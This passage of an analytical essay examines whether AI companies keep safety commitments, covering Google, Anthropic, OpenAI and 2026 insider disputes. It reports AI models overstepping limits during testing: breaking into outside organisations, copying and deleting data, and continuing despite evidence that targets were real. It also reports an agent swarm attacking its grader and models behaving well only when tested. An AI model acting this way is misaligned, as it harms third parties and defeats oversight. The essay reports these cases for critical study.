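Unlike the participants in those experiments, companies sometimes lose money by keeping a promise. A few have had to choose between a published commitment and a contract, a launch or keeping up with rivals. These decisions are better evidence of what a company will give up than its principles are. But journalists and courts record them because they are dramatic, so they can't show how often companies in general keep or drop commitments. They also can't show what the same company would have done without the commitment.

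### Google and military work

In 2018 Google was working on Project Maven, a Pentagon programme that used machine learning to analyse drone footage. Thousands of employees signed a letter objecting to the company's part in "the business of war". On 1 June Google told its staff that it would not renew the contract, and six days later its chief executive, Sundar Pichai, published the AI Principles. They listed applications that Google would not pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates internationally accepted norms.

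The weapons pledge covered technology whose main purpose is to injure people or directly help someone to do so. Google could have argued that software for labelling drone footage fell outside this definition, so the pledge might not have ruled out the project that led to it. Pichai also wrote that the company would keep working with the military in areas such as cybersecurity and training.

Four months later Google withdrew from the competition for a Pentagon cloud computing contract worth up to $10 billion. The company said it could not be sure the work would fit its principles, and that parts of the contract required government certifications it did not have. The withdrawal was a large sacrifice for those principles only if the first reason was decisive. The Pentagon continued Maven with other contractors, including Palantir, so Google's refusal changed who did the work but may not have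 changed the amount done.

On 26 March 2019 Google announced an external council to advise it on hard questions under the principles, such as facial recognition. More than 2,000 employees petitioned against one member, the president of the conservative Heritage Foundation, because of her views on transgender people and immigrants. Google dissolved the council after nine days, saying that it could not work as intended. Biddle and colleagues object instead to the council's design, because its members were unpaid, it was to meet four times a year, and Google's engineers were free to ignore its advice. Dissolving the council answered the employees' complaint about its membership, but Google did not replace it with a more powerful body. The episode is poor evidence that companies put profit before ethics, since the pressure came from staff who thought the council was not ethical enough. It does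 show how little commitment Google had to the council.

The weapons pledge lasted until February 2025, when Google removed the whole list of applications it would not pursue. By then several rivals had opened their models to military customers. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, and James Manyika, a Google senior vice-president, explained the change in a post introducing the company's annual report on responsible AI. They wrote that countries were competing for leadership in AI and argued that democracies should lead its development. Google replaced the list with a promise of human oversight and respect for widely accepted principles of international law and human rights. Human Rights Watch said the decision showed why voluntary principles can't substitute for binding law.

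That criticism seems right about the pledge's durability, because Google could delete it without anyone's permission. But the pledge stood for more than six years, and outsiders don't know which projects Google turned down in that time. When Google removed the pledge, its staff also lost text they could have quoted to oppose another project like Maven.

### Anthropic's promise to pause

Anthropic's 2023 promise to pause if its protections fell behind its models lasted until 24 February 2026, when the company rewrote its Responsible Scaling Policy. Anthropic (2026) gave three reasons:

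- Its tests no longer gave clear answers. Its models passed most of the quick tests of biological knowledge, so it could not argue that the risk was low, but these tests were not enough to show that the risk was high. A laboratory trial was also inconclusive, and such trials take so long that stronger models are available before they finish.
- Governments had turned towards competitiveness and economic growth, and safety had made little headway in federal policy.
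- One company might be unable to build the protections that the highest danger levels called for. RAND, a research institute, had found that security against the most capable states was "currently not possible" and would probably need government help.

Anthropic says it could have kept the old structure by defining the higher levels so that they were easy to meet, but that this would have undermined the policy's spirit. An open retreat is better because critics can see it and object. The company also credits the old policy with leading it to develop filters against requests for help with chemical and biological weapons, and to put the stricter protections into effect in May 2025. By the company's own account, then, a voluntary policy made a developer build something it might otherwise have put off, which critics say never happens.

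Anthropic now makes the replacement argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), warning that if one developer paused while others moved ahead without strong protections, the least careful would set the pace. Anthropic adds that this situation "has not yet arisen", so it gave up the promise before keeping it had become as damaging as the company feared. Its remaining commitments depend on what competitors do.

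| Situation | What Anthropic promises |
|---|---|
| Clear evidence that no competitor will soon have a comparable highly capable model | To delay until it can argue strongly that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it loses its lead |
| Strong evidence that every competitor at this level has contained the risk | To match or exceed their protections, and delay until it does |
| A competitor adopts a much better safeguard that Anthropic could afford | To make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily to delay |
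| A close competitor is careless | No promise to delay |

The last row describes a gap in the policy. Anthropic promises to delay when it is far ahead or when its rivals are already careful, which is when it would lose the least by delaying. Campos had seen this weakness in the "white knight clause". Anthropic could reply that a promise it expected to break would have been worth even less.

Anthropic replaced its old commitment with public goals, on which it will grade itself, and a report on the risks of its models every three to six months. Outside experts must review some of these reports. Readers will learn more about Anthropic's reasoning than before, but the company calls the goals "nonbinding".

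Anthropic had been changing its *Responsible Scaling Policy* for some time. In October 2024 it lengthened the interval between full assessments from three months to six, explaining that the shorter interval made its teams put frequent testing ahead of good testing. In March 2025 it dropped a commitment to define the tests for the next danger level before building models at the current one. On 14 May 2025, the month its stricter protections came into force, it narrowed the range of insiders its security had to protect against. The changelog shows that the company could adjust each requirement as it came closer to applying, though it didn't steadily weaken the policy, since other changes added danger thresholds and internal oversight. Anthropic revised the policy four more times between April and July 2026, according to the changelog of a later version (*Responsible Scaling Policy*, 2026).

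Holden Karnofsky, who works at Anthropic but was giving his own views, expected the move away from "hard commitments" to upset people. He pointed out that the company had always been able to revise the policy, and had warned that it might do so if other developers made no similar commitments. But he accepted that people could easily have thought it was binding itself. Anthropic had benefited from a reputation as a company that would stop, and its customers and lawmakers could not have known how much weight to give the exception. When people overlook such an exception, even a sincere promise can legitimise a company as effectively as an insincere one.

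### Anthropic and the Pentagon

On the day Anthropic published the new policy, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, met Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth to discuss a different commitment. The company's terms for the Pentagon, which the Trump administration calls the Department of War, had always prohibited using its Claude models for mass surveillance of Americans or lethal autonomous warfare. They permitted many other uses, including offensive cyber operations and the analysis of foreign intelligence, according to the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026). In July 2025 the Pentagon had awarded Anthropic a two-year agreement worth up to $200 million.

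That autumn the Pentagon asked for permission to use Claude "for all lawful uses". Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions, but not those two. In January 2026 Hegseth ordered officials to put similar wording into every contract for AI services. He gave the order in a section of his memorandum headed "Clarifying 'Responsible AI'", where he promised to replace "Utopian Idealism" with "Hard-Nosed Realism". Under this approach to responsible AI, the Pentagon's contracts would set no limits on use beyond those already in law.

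At the meeting on 24 February, Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. If it refused, he would designate it a supply chain risk, a label Congress created for suppliers through which an adversary might sabotage military systems. Or he might use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply Claude without the restrictions. The court later noted that he was threatening to treat Anthropic either as a danger to national security or as essential to it.

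Amodei refused on 26 February, saying that the company "cannot in good conscience" give the access requested. He did not object to military work as such. Amodei (2026), in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War*, stressed that Anthropic had been the first leading AI company to put its models on the government's classified networks. The next day President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth barred military contractors from doing any business with it.

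Anthropic had different reasons for its two limits. It considered Claude too unreliable for autonomous weapons, an objection that a better model could remove. Someone who opposes all autonomous weapons would therefore find this position quite weak. Anthropic also argued that AI makes possible forms of surveillance that existing law was not written to address. This objection is closer to refusal, because a more reliable model would make such surveillance more effective.

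Critics on the government's side thought Anthropic was claiming power it should not have. Hegseth accused it of seeking a veto over military operations and of "corporate virtue-signaling". Thayer (2026), in *AFPI Responds to Federal Court’s Ruling*, a statement from the America First Policy Institute, argued that a supplier that keeps control over lawful military uses creates uncertainty in operations. This argument should trouble critics of responsible AI who say companies have no right to decide which risks the public bears, because an elected government was saying much the same. But Anthropic had offered to help the Pentagon move to another supplier, so its refusal to take part left the government free to buy elsewhere. The demand also came from the executive, and Congress had not voted on whether the military may use AI in these ways.

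Two courts reached opposite results under different laws. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin of the Northern District of California held that the government had unlawfully retaliated against Anthropic for its speech and denied it due process. The government's entire rationale was in a four-page memorandum written after two of the three actions it was supposed to justify. On the day Anthropic received its formal designation, the memorandum's author emailed Amodei about the draft contract, "I think we are very close here." Lin found the email hard to reconcile with a fear of sabotage. She added that the Pentagon was free to choose another supplier.

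On 25 September the federal appeals court in Washington upheld a parallel designation by two votes to one. The majority found enough evidence that built-in restrictions and the unresolved contract dispute could make Claude unreliable in military operations (ABC News, *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk*, 2026). Judge Karen LeCraft Henderson dissented, writing that the law does not treat "honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions" as a supply chain risk. Lin's ruling remained in effect. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full appeals court to rehear the case, which was still open in November (Civil Rights Litigation Clearinghouse, *Anthropic PBC v. United States Department of War*). In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic's Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thought a rehearing likely because the same court had reversed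 decisions favouring the executive in three major cases since 2018.

If the appeals ruling stands, safety restrictions could become more expensive for other companies too. CCIA, a trade association of technology companies, warns in *D.C. Circuit’s Anthropic Decision Expands the Range of Activities* (2026) that the decision widens what counts as a supply chain risk and leaves contractors less certain of their position. A company deciding whether to publish a limit on military use now has to consider that the government might exclude it because of that limit.

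The refusal is strong evidence that Anthropic meant what it said about these two limits. It kept them after an explicit threat, and told the appeals court that it could lose contracts worth hundreds of millions or even billions of dollars. The Pentagon official behind the memorandum accused the company of using the negotiations for public relations, and the surge in downloads that followed shows the publicity had value. But the limits were in Anthropic's terms from the start, and the two sides were discussing them in private by early December, before the press coverage that the court describes. Publicity may have made the refusal easier but can't be the only explanation.

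It is much less clear whether the refusal reduced harm. Anthropic can't see what the military asks Claude to do, and it can't alter or shut down a model once the military has it. This helped the company in court, because it made sabotage implausible. It also means that the two limits worked only if the Pentagon kept its word. OpenAI made its own deal with the Pentagon hours after the government punished Anthropic, as Huamani (2026) reported with the Associated Press. In a leaked internal memo, Amodei called the safeguards in that deal "safety theater". Some OpenAI and Google employees nevertheless filed a brief supporting Anthropic. Outsiders can't tell whether the refusal prevented any surveillance, because they would have to compare how the military used the two companies' models, and that information is secret.

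### Harm during testing

Safe deployment concerns the release of a product, but in the summer of 2026 several companies disclosed that their models had broken into other organisations' computer systems during testing. OpenAI reported on 21 July that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment in an incident that affected the AI company Hugging Face. On 30 July, Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) described three cases in which Claude models had entered the systems of three organisations. Meta disclosed its own case in early August.

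The fullest account is *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents*, which Anthropic published in September after finding a fourth case. An outside partner had built all the exercises involved. The models were told that they were in a simulation without internet access, but a configuration mistake had left them able to reach the internet. As is usual in such tests, the models ran without the safeguards Anthropic adds to its released products.

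| Model | What it did | Anthropic's assessment |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos 5 | Published malicious software that 15 outside systems installed, then entered a security company's database | The most worrying case: it continued despite strong evidence that the systems were real |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | Attacked a real company whose name resembled the fictional target's, copied user data in bulk and deleted records | It recognised the company as real but assumed the attack was part of the exercise |
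| Internal research model | Broke into outsiders' accounts | It misread the evidence, but stopped once it concluded that the target was real |
| Early version of Claude Opus 4.6 | Broke into outsiders' systems after it failed to end its task | Not yet studied in the same depth |

In July Anthropic said these were closer to operational failures and that the models seemed to believe they were in a simulation. It withdrew this explanation in September. It now thinks the models interpreted evidence in ways that favoured carrying on and were willing to do harm to complete a task. It also says it should not have made strong claims about what a model believed from what the model wrote. When researchers altered the record to make it clearer that Mythos 5 was not in a simulation, the model still attacked, and stood down only when the evidence was unambiguous.

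Anthropic's tests before release did not show how severe the problem was. It has since added more, including a simulated version of the Mythos 5 exercise. Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action in about 80% of attempts, and two newer models did so in about 30%. Anthropic is unsure how well these figures predict behaviour outside a simulation. The case suggests that a developer can follow its testing procedure and still learn about a serious fault from the people it has harmed or, as here, from its own records months later.

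Those records were also hard to search. Anthropic's first scan covered about 141,000 transcripts and missed the fourth incident. A second scan covered about 481 million. Claude reviewed the 9.2 million that looked suspicious, and the scan found no other cases as serious. No outsider could have searched the records this way without the company's help. Anthropic has since given METR, the testing organisation formerly called ARC Evals, wide access for an independent investigation.

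These incidents show that the idea of safe deployment leaves out harm done before release. Multiplying harm per use (*h*) by the number of uses (*n*) gives zero for a product that nobody can use yet. A fuller formula would be *D* + *h* × *n*, where *D* is the harm done during development and testing. Filters and age limits on the finished product lower *h*, and keeping the product off the market brings *n* to zero, but neither affects *D*. The people who bear that harm are not customers and never agreed to take part in a test. A company can limit *D* by isolating and monitoring its tests, or by deciding earlier not to build a model with such abilities. This supports the view of Campos and colleagues that developers should decide before the final training run how much risk they will accept.

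Defenders of testing can reasonably reply that the incidents are a reason to build better test environments. Developers need to test models without safeguards to find out what they can do, and Anthropic believes that none of the four incidents would have happened if its partner's environments had been isolated as intended. It also found that the filters on one of its released models would have blocked the three cases it studied in depth. But poor isolation does not explain a separate case reported by the UK AI Security Institute, a government body. The testers had deliberately given Mythos 5 internet access, and the model still took unauthorised actions, as Anthropic's *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026) acknowledges.

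Some observers wondered whether the disclosures were advertising, since a model that can break into companies must be powerful. Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* quotes an analyst's mocking paraphrase of Anthropic's message: "We are much better than OpenAI. We got 3." The July announcement may have been advertising, but the September assessment is harder to explain that way. In it, Anthropic dropped an explanation that partly excused its models and called them reckless instead, and few customers want to give reckless software access to their files. The disclosures also brought political trouble. American lawmakers stepped up work on an "AI Kill Switch" bill, according to *OpenAI tightens controls on its new model over cybersecurity risks* (2026), a news report that Representative Ted Lieu republished on his website.

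### OpenAI's pause

News reports in August 2026 said that OpenAI had paused training, and some accounts attribute the pause to the company's frontier safety framework, the Preparedness Framework. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026), published on 18 August, confirms that the company stopped reinforcement learning, a late stage of training, for two weeks on its latest models intended for release. Its largest planned reinforcement learning run was still on hold while it did smaller experiments. Other work on Astra, a model it had not yet released, was also waiting for more secure computing environments.

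It is less certain that the framework forced OpenAI to pause. The company gives two causes: the Hugging Face incident, and preliminary evidence that Astra "may meet" the framework's Critical threshold for cyberattack ability. The framework therefore supplied the threshold that made this evidence alarming, but OpenAI does not say that the framework required a pause, and it describes its new measures as going beyond the current version.

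OpenAI says the work brought "great cost and delays" to its research, and it estimates that its new monitoring adds about 20% to the computing needed to run the models it watches. The company has an interest in describing its sacrifice as large, and two weeks is only about 4% of a year. The delay to Astra was also temporary, since the public could use a model called GPT-6.2 Astra by November. Still, OpenAI did more than most frameworks promise. When it first slowed Astra, Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) suggested that no leading company had previously committed to slowing one of its own models over cyber risks. The article contrasted this with Anthropic's decision in February to drop its promise to pause.

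Nolan (2026) reported in *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* that Anthropic had also paused some training by early September. Six months earlier, the company had argued that a developer that paused alone could make the world less safe. The two pauses show that leading companies can briefly stop parts of their work without waiting for an agreement or a law. They provide little evidence about whether a company could sustain the pause Anthropic had once promised, which might have lasted until someone solved a hard safety problem, while competitors kept training.

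## The 2026 dispute over safety work at AI companies

On 8 September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and accused the company of gambling with people's lives. Four days later Dario Amodei, its chief executive, asked the AI industry to slow down. The argument that followed was about how dangerous AI is and whether careful people inside a dangerous industry restrain it or give it an excuse to carry on.

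### The case for taking part

In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) describes Anthropic's strategy as a "middle way". He says that if nobody careful builds AI, people will lose its benefits or authoritarian governments will get it first, but that building it too fast is reckless. Anthropic therefore tries to build carefully, succeed commercially and make other companies compete on safety, which he calls a "race to the top".

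A sequel that November, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), explains how a careful company could change the others. Rivals can adopt the safety techniques it publishes, and its analyses of risk can help the public and lawmakers oversee the industry. Its reputation also attracts researchers its rivals want to hire. When candidates join Anthropic because of some responsible practice, Amodei asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that once a few do, those companies almost always become much more interested in the practice.

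Amodei has an obvious interest in this account, but a critic accepts part of it. In *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, CA23 (2026) calls the strategy "deeply flawed" but grants that Anthropic has probably improved some competitors' safety practices and that commercial success is extremely useful for influencing policy.

Amodei gives two reasons for slowing down now. The first is that AI has advanced much faster since about the summer because it increasingly helps build its successors. The second is the Hugging Face incident, in which a swarm of OpenAI's agents attacked targets nobody had asked them to attack and tried to hack the system that graded them. He fears that within six to twelve months a more capable but no better aligned swarm could take over the internet. A slowdown made little sense to him in 2023 because models were too weak to teach researchers much about dangerous behaviour.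 He compares studying those models to studying human psychology by experimenting on bacteria. He thinks today's models are worth studying and that an extra year or two of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk.

His plan has three steps, which companies and governments need not take in order:

1. Each leading company gives outside evaluators, such as METR, the kind of access an employee has, so that they can check its safety practices and report incidents.
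2. Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on the rate of unchecked progress, with government help where competition law gets in the way.
3. Democratic governments try to reach agreements with authoritarian ones, as far as anyone can verify compliance.

Anthropic committed to the first step immediately and has since begun working with embedded evaluators. In November Amodei outlined a law that would also require risk assessments, testing and audits, and set speed limits to prevent AI from fully automating its own improvement. He still considers stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", though he says Anthropic would stop if it concluded that nobody could build AI safely.

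Amodei admits that his strategy has a drawback. A leading company can pull others upward more strongly, "but being ahead also accelerates the field". He adds in a footnote that the race to the top works to some extent even for a company that isn't leading. If a company in third place can also set norms, publish research and advise lawmakers, then Anthropic has to show that the extra influence it gets from leading is worth the extra speed.

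### Coxon's resignation

Jacob Coxon worked on pretraining, the first and largest stage of training a model, for three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic. When he resigned on 8 September, he wrote on X that neither company was acting responsibly and that both were "racing straight to self-improving superintelligence". *The AI safety vibe shift* (Newton, 2026) reported that the post received 159 million views within days. Coxon also urged other staff to rethink their work, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Anthropic worker quits over AI firms ‘gambling with our lives’* (2026).

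Coxon said the companies' safety work was inadequate to the pressure under which people do it. The Next Web's *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* points out that he did not call the work fake. His criticism was therefore not an accusation of ethics washing. A company with an excellent safety team could still deserve it if the company set a pace the team could not match.

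Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, publicly agreed that people at the company believe AI could kill everyone. He put the chance at more than 10% within the next decade, in a post that Newport quotes in *Anthropic Just Threatened to Kill Billions of People. This Is Not Okay*. But Hubinger kept his job, so two people who both thought AI might kill everyone made opposite choices. Believing in the danger does not settle whether to take part, which depends on how much someone thinks they can reduce the danger from inside and how much their work adds to it.

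Amodei played the criticism down. When the television journalist Anderson Cooper asked whether he believed AI could kill all humans, he replied that Coxon had not mainly been worried about Anthropic. *Anthropic is not living up to its ideals* (So8res, 2026) reports that Coxon disavowed this claim almost immediately. The claim is also hard to reconcile with the resignation post, which says "neither company".

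One weakness of the post was its lack of detail. A reporter for Fortune (2026) complained that it left the public anxious and unsure what to do next. The post's best-known lines describe what people at the companies believe and how recklessly they behave in general. Outsiders can't check these descriptions the way they could check a claim about a particular launch or a cancelled test.

### Zarkesh on the need to lead

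Shaya Zarkesh, a former colleague, gave a fuller account of how good intentions might make the race worse. He joined Anthropic in October 2024, worked on training models to use computers, later led a research infrastructure team, and left around the end of August 2026. In *A Letter to My Former Colleagues*, Zarkesh (2026) writes that he no longer feels confident that the world is better off because Anthropic exists, though he believes that its founders were sincere and that Amodei cares immensely about the world.

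Zarkesh's argument starts from the belief that Anthropic is more likely than its competitors to do good. Anyone who believes this has an altruistic reason to keep Anthropic ahead, and so finds it easier to accept a weaker safety policy if a stronger one would slow the company down. Zarkesh thinks this explains how Anthropic's strategy changed. At first the company was unsure whether to do capabilities research at all. Later it planned to stay near the frontier without accelerating it, and eventually it came to see progress towards self-improving AI as desirable. He also cites Anthropic's removal of its promise to pause.

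He then describes an incentive to think badly of competitors, especially OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman. The more Anthropic trusts them, the harder it finds it to justify its own speed on safety grounds. A simple calculation shows why. Let *c* be the chance of disaster if the careful company leads, and *v* the chance if a rival leads. Suppose that racing raises the careful company's chance of leading by *d*, but adds *s* to the chance of disaster whoever leads, because everyone has less time. Racing then reduces the overall risk only if

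*d*(*v* − *c*) > *s*.

Suppose the company puts the risk at 10% if it leads and 20% if a rival does, and racing raises its chance of leading from 30% to 50%. The better chance of leading then lowers the risk by two percentage points, so racing helps if the lost time adds less than that. If the company decides that the rival's risk is 12%, the benefit falls to 0.4 points, even though its own conduct hasn't changed. A company that wants to keep racing therefore has a motive to believe the 20%, and its staff may share that motive without noticing. Zarkesh says he did not appreciate the extent of his own motivated reasoning until he left.

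Anthropic could also use the calculation to answer him. Its distrust of competitors may be correct even if it is motivated. In CA23's view, Anthropic's models are obviously less misaligned than OpenAI's in everyday ways, which would make *v* larger than *c*. Zarkesh gives no estimate of *s*. He says Anthropic accelerated the race by advancing the frontier, putting pressure on OpenAI and Google, and building models that Chinese companies could learn from through distillation. These mechanisms are plausible, but he doesn't show how much later the same advances would have come without Anthropic.

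Zarkesh credits Anthropic with recently admitting outside evaluators, delaying its next large pretraining run and moving a substantial number of capabilities researchers to safety. He thinks it could now do a great deal of good by trusting its competitors more. As an example of such trust, he cites OpenAI's decision to publish its models' perplexity losses, which measure how well a model predicts text. These figures could help companies agree on a pace, and OpenAI released them without a promise that others would do the same. Zarkesh accepts that OpenAI may favour this measure partly because it suits OpenAI, and that almost any measure is open to reasonable objections. But he worries that Anthropic may be unable to tell its reasonable objections from its competitive ones.

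### Researchers with leverage

The ethics staff whom Ali and colleagues interviewed usually had no authority over product teams. Some researchers who build the most capable models are in a much stronger position. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026), an Axios report published on 2 October, describes a small group so hard to replace that companies have offered a few of them hundreds of millions of dollars. An OpenAI investor told Curi that chief executives must prioritise safety and embrace regulation to keep these researchers.

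OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, scrapped plans to give another $25 million to a pro-AI political group that some researchers had criticised. Employees told Curi that they had helped move OpenAI from resisting regulation towards working with lawmakers. The company recently backed a transparency bill in Illinois and, at the last moment, an independent auditing bill in California. Its spokesperson welcomed internal debate but said that "what ultimately drives our policy positions is what we're seeing in our own technology". Both explanations could be true. Curi's sources also said that executives had adapted to a political backlash and now tried to shape regulation in their favour because they expected it anyway.

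This is some of the better evidence for staying inside. It also shows the limits of staying, since OpenAI fired three employees on 1 October for allegedly mishandling sensitive information. The researchers have this influence because the companies need them to build the models. If they stop, they can speak more freely but lose most of their leverage, which is roughly the exchange Coxon made.

Axios reported on 24 November that many employees at Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models. The report drew on more than 20 interviews, according to The New Voice of Ukraine's *OpenAI and Anthropic researchers warn new AI models may be too powerful*. Some of the experts thought people could keep control of much more capable systems, while others wanted to pause the training of new models. One of the experts' main worries was that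 models can recognise when they are being tested and behave well only during the test.

OpenAI responded that new safety requirements could slow its releases. Anthropic said that keeping a model internal does not make it safe, and that it might slow down or hold back. Break-ins during testing that summer had shown that Anthropic's point about internal models is correct, but it is at least as good a reason not to train the model. Amodei has also said that Anthropic will not yield to pressure from business or politicians, and that it will not speed up training or release until it has enough confidence in safety and human control, though he did not say how much is enough.

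### The smokescreen charge

Many outsiders doubted that the companies were sincere. Legum (2026), in *Is AI safety a smokescreen?*, called Amodei's proposals "relatively toothless" and saw no substantive sign that Anthropic was reining in its models. The claim about Anthropic's models was too strong even in September, because the company had already paused some training, and the later delay to its pretraining run weakens the claim further. Legum also thought it unclear what access for outside evaluators would mean in practice, and he was right that most of the plan depended on agreements and laws that did not exist.

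Weak proposals may come from timid people as easily as from dishonest ones, so the charge of deceit also needs a motive. Critics have suggested three:

- *Advertising*: a product that could kill everyone must be powerful enough to run a business.
- *Distraction*: talk of extinction draws attention away from harms that AI does now.
- *Regulatory capture*: frightened lawmakers will write rules that only a few large companies can meet.

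In *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, Alexander (2026) considers all three stories clearly false. He argues that experts outside the companies are just as worried, that company leaders gave the same warnings before they had companies, and that such plots would be "incredibly dumb".

He cites a 2024 survey by Grace and colleagues for the views of outside experts. It covered 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at large AI conferences, and he describes most of them as academics with no company affiliation. Over half gave at least a 10% chance that AI would cause human extinction or a similarly permanent and severe loss of human power, and 72% wanted more priority for AI safety research. With that many respondents, random sampling error is only about 2.5 percentage points either way. A bigger concern is that researchers who fear AI may have been more likely to respond. The survey shows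 that this fear is common among people who don't work for Anthropic or OpenAI, but it can't show that AI will kill anyone, since publishing in the field doesn't make a person good at forecasting.

Alexander also points to Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who shared the Turing Award with Yann LeCun for their work on deep learning. Both began warning of catastrophe in 2023. Alexander says that neither was affiliated with a major AI company, though Hinton worked at Google until he resigned to speak out. LeCun, who runs an AI company worth $3 billion, isn't worried. Of the three, the one with the largest apparent stake in the industry is therefore the least alarmed. The advertising theory predicts the opposite, though three people are too few to prove much.

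The early warnings are better evidence about Amodei himself. In October 2013, when neither OpenAI nor Anthropic existed and he did not work in technology, he discussed the danger of superintelligence in a recorded debate. In 2017, as an OpenAI employee, he told a podcast that he feared an arms race in which companies let safety slide, and hoped they would cooperate. He can't have invented these fears to sell Claude. The warnings also weaken Ball's argument, in *We're all going to die, but not from AI*, that the AI industry imposed the story of extinction.

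People can come to benefit from a belief they have long held, so each motive needs its own test. If the warnings were advertising, executives should sound more frightened in public than in private, but Coxon wrote in the post quoted in Axios' *Anthropic insiders warn AI could kill all humans* (2026) that many executives soften their language for the press and "express fear privately". Amodei's television interview fits this, because he told Cooper that the chance of things going wrong was "not all that high". Alarming talk also annoys some investors. Fortune (2026) describes Amodei defending his statements about risk in August after comments by one of them, Gavin Baker.

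Alexander's claim that the plots would be dumb has looked weaker since Anthropic went public. According to *AISN #86* (Hiscott and Hendrycks, 2026), the company raised more than $81 billion on 19 November at a valuation of $1.5 trillion, the largest initial public offering ever. Two months of talk about human extinction did not frighten investors away, though this doesn't show that the talk attracted them. They may have bought the shares because of the company's revenue.

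His evidence has little bearing on whether warnings of extinction distract people from AI's existing harms. Lennard (2026), in *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, argues that presenting a choice between apocalypse and redemption encourages people to ignore data centres and AI weapons while executives get rich. The warnings could have this effect even if executives sincerely fear extinction. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare how much people care about surveillance or job losses, and what lawmakers do about them, with and without the warnings. Someone frightened by the thought of extinction might lose interest in a biased hiring tool, or might start to distrust AI companies in general.

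Present and future harms have also become harder to separate. The models that broke into other organisations' computers in 2026 caused harm in the present, through the kind of loss of control that safety researchers had predicted. Lennard's complaint is more persuasive about remedies. Amodei's three steps concern alignment, safety standards and speed, and a company could carry out all of them while building more data centres and selling to the military.

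Regulatory capture is the hardest motive to dismiss, because a rule can both reduce risk and protect a large company. In February 2025, Vice President JD Vance suggested that companies asking for regulation might be trying to crush future competitors, according to Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment*. Critics now have more specific evidence. According to Techdirt, Nvidia organised a letter in July 2026 defending open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. OpenAI and Google signed it late, and Anthropic did not sign. Anthropic has never released such a model. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Versus Anthropic*, judged that a leaked bill drafted by the company was not clearly better than no bill, because it would have overridden so much state law.

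Critics can also cite one of Amodei's own arguments, that coordinated pacing would give developers time for safety work "without sacrificing commercial advantage". A limit on pace that applies to every company tends to preserve their current ranking, and Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, points out that Anthropic is currently winning. On the other hand, Amodei's rules would mainly burden the most capable developers, including his own company, and embedded evaluators would make it easier to catch Anthropic breaking a promise. Readers can judge such a rule without knowing Amodei's motives, by asking who would have to change their conduct and who would find it harder to compete.

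### What sincerity leaves open

If Amodei, Hubinger and Coxon all mean what they say, the accusation of deceit is wrong about them. The charge that safety work legitimises the race could still be true, because it doesn't depend on anyone lying. Sincerity may even strengthen the legitimising effect, since talented people are more willing to help a company whose concern is genuine.

Amodei's story about recruitment shows how this could happen. He says many people joined Anthropic because of its responsible practices. He tells the story to show that good practices spread to rivals, but it also means that safety work attracts people who make the models more capable. Zarkesh, for example, says he joined largely because he believed the founders' premise, and his first job was training models to use computers. This is an adoption effect in the job market that adds researchers, and its size depends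 on what they would have done otherwise. Someone who would have gone to OpenAI adds little to the overall speed of the race, less than someone who would have stayed at a university.

Karpf is willing to grant that Amodei's concern is genuine but objects to giving him so much power. In *Okay, But Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), a newsletter about the article, he argues that Amodei's moral concerns and his self-interest can't be aligned, and notes that Amodei was not worried enough to delay the share offering. He also rejects the comparison between embedded evaluators and bank supervisors, because the government can punish a bank that ignores its supervisors and METR has no such power. Amodei partly agrees, since he wants governments to require evaluators at every leading company. Until they do, evaluators can tell the public that Anthropic has broken a commitment but can't force it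 to comply.

Some critics think that a company is wrong to build a technology it believes could be catastrophic. Current Affairs' *If You Think Your Product Could Wipe Out Humanity, It Shouldn’t Exist* makes this objection. Anthropic responds with the replacement argument. So8res doesn't claim to know whether that argument excuses building a dangerous technology more safely than competitors would, but he argues that anyone who relies on it takes on a greater duty to do everything they can to change the circumstances that force the choice. By this standard, Amodei's call for a slowdown counts in his favour. It would count against Anthropic if the company rejected every workable agreement that threatened its lead, as Zarkesh fears it will.

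Safety researchers are on both sides of this dispute. The day before the share offering, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit that has long warned about extinction from AI, led a public statement against Anthropic's risk-taking. More than 1,000 people signed it, including Nobel laureates. The signatories share Anthropic's fear of AI but do not accept that this fear justifies the company's conduct.

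### What insiders can know

An insider is a good witness to what colleagues say in private, who wins arguments and how a policy changed. Coxon could report that executives were more frightened than they admitted, and Zarkesh that the company set a high bar for any decision that might endanger its lead. Neither could observe what OpenAI or Google would have done if Anthropic had never existed. Amodei can't either, so his belief that the company reduces total risk and Zarkesh's doubt about it are both informed guesses. Inside knowledge also provides limited evidence about the chance of extinction, an event nobody has observed. Ball (2026) goes further in *Apocalyptic AI fantasies are a stupid, annoying distraction from its real problems*, saying that working in the industry makes people less reliable commentators. That seems too sweeping, because insiders see unreleased models, but Zarkesh's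 account of shared bias gives it some support.

Selection affects both those who stay and those who leave. Anthropic looks for altruistic employees, and people who decide its safety work is useless have a reason to quit, so the remaining staff will tend to believe in it. Few people leave, according to Zarkesh, and those who leave quietly don't make the news. The Axios interviews show that serious disagreement exists inside both companies, but not how common each view is. An anonymous staff survey, run by an outsider and published with its response rate, would measure that better than resignations do.

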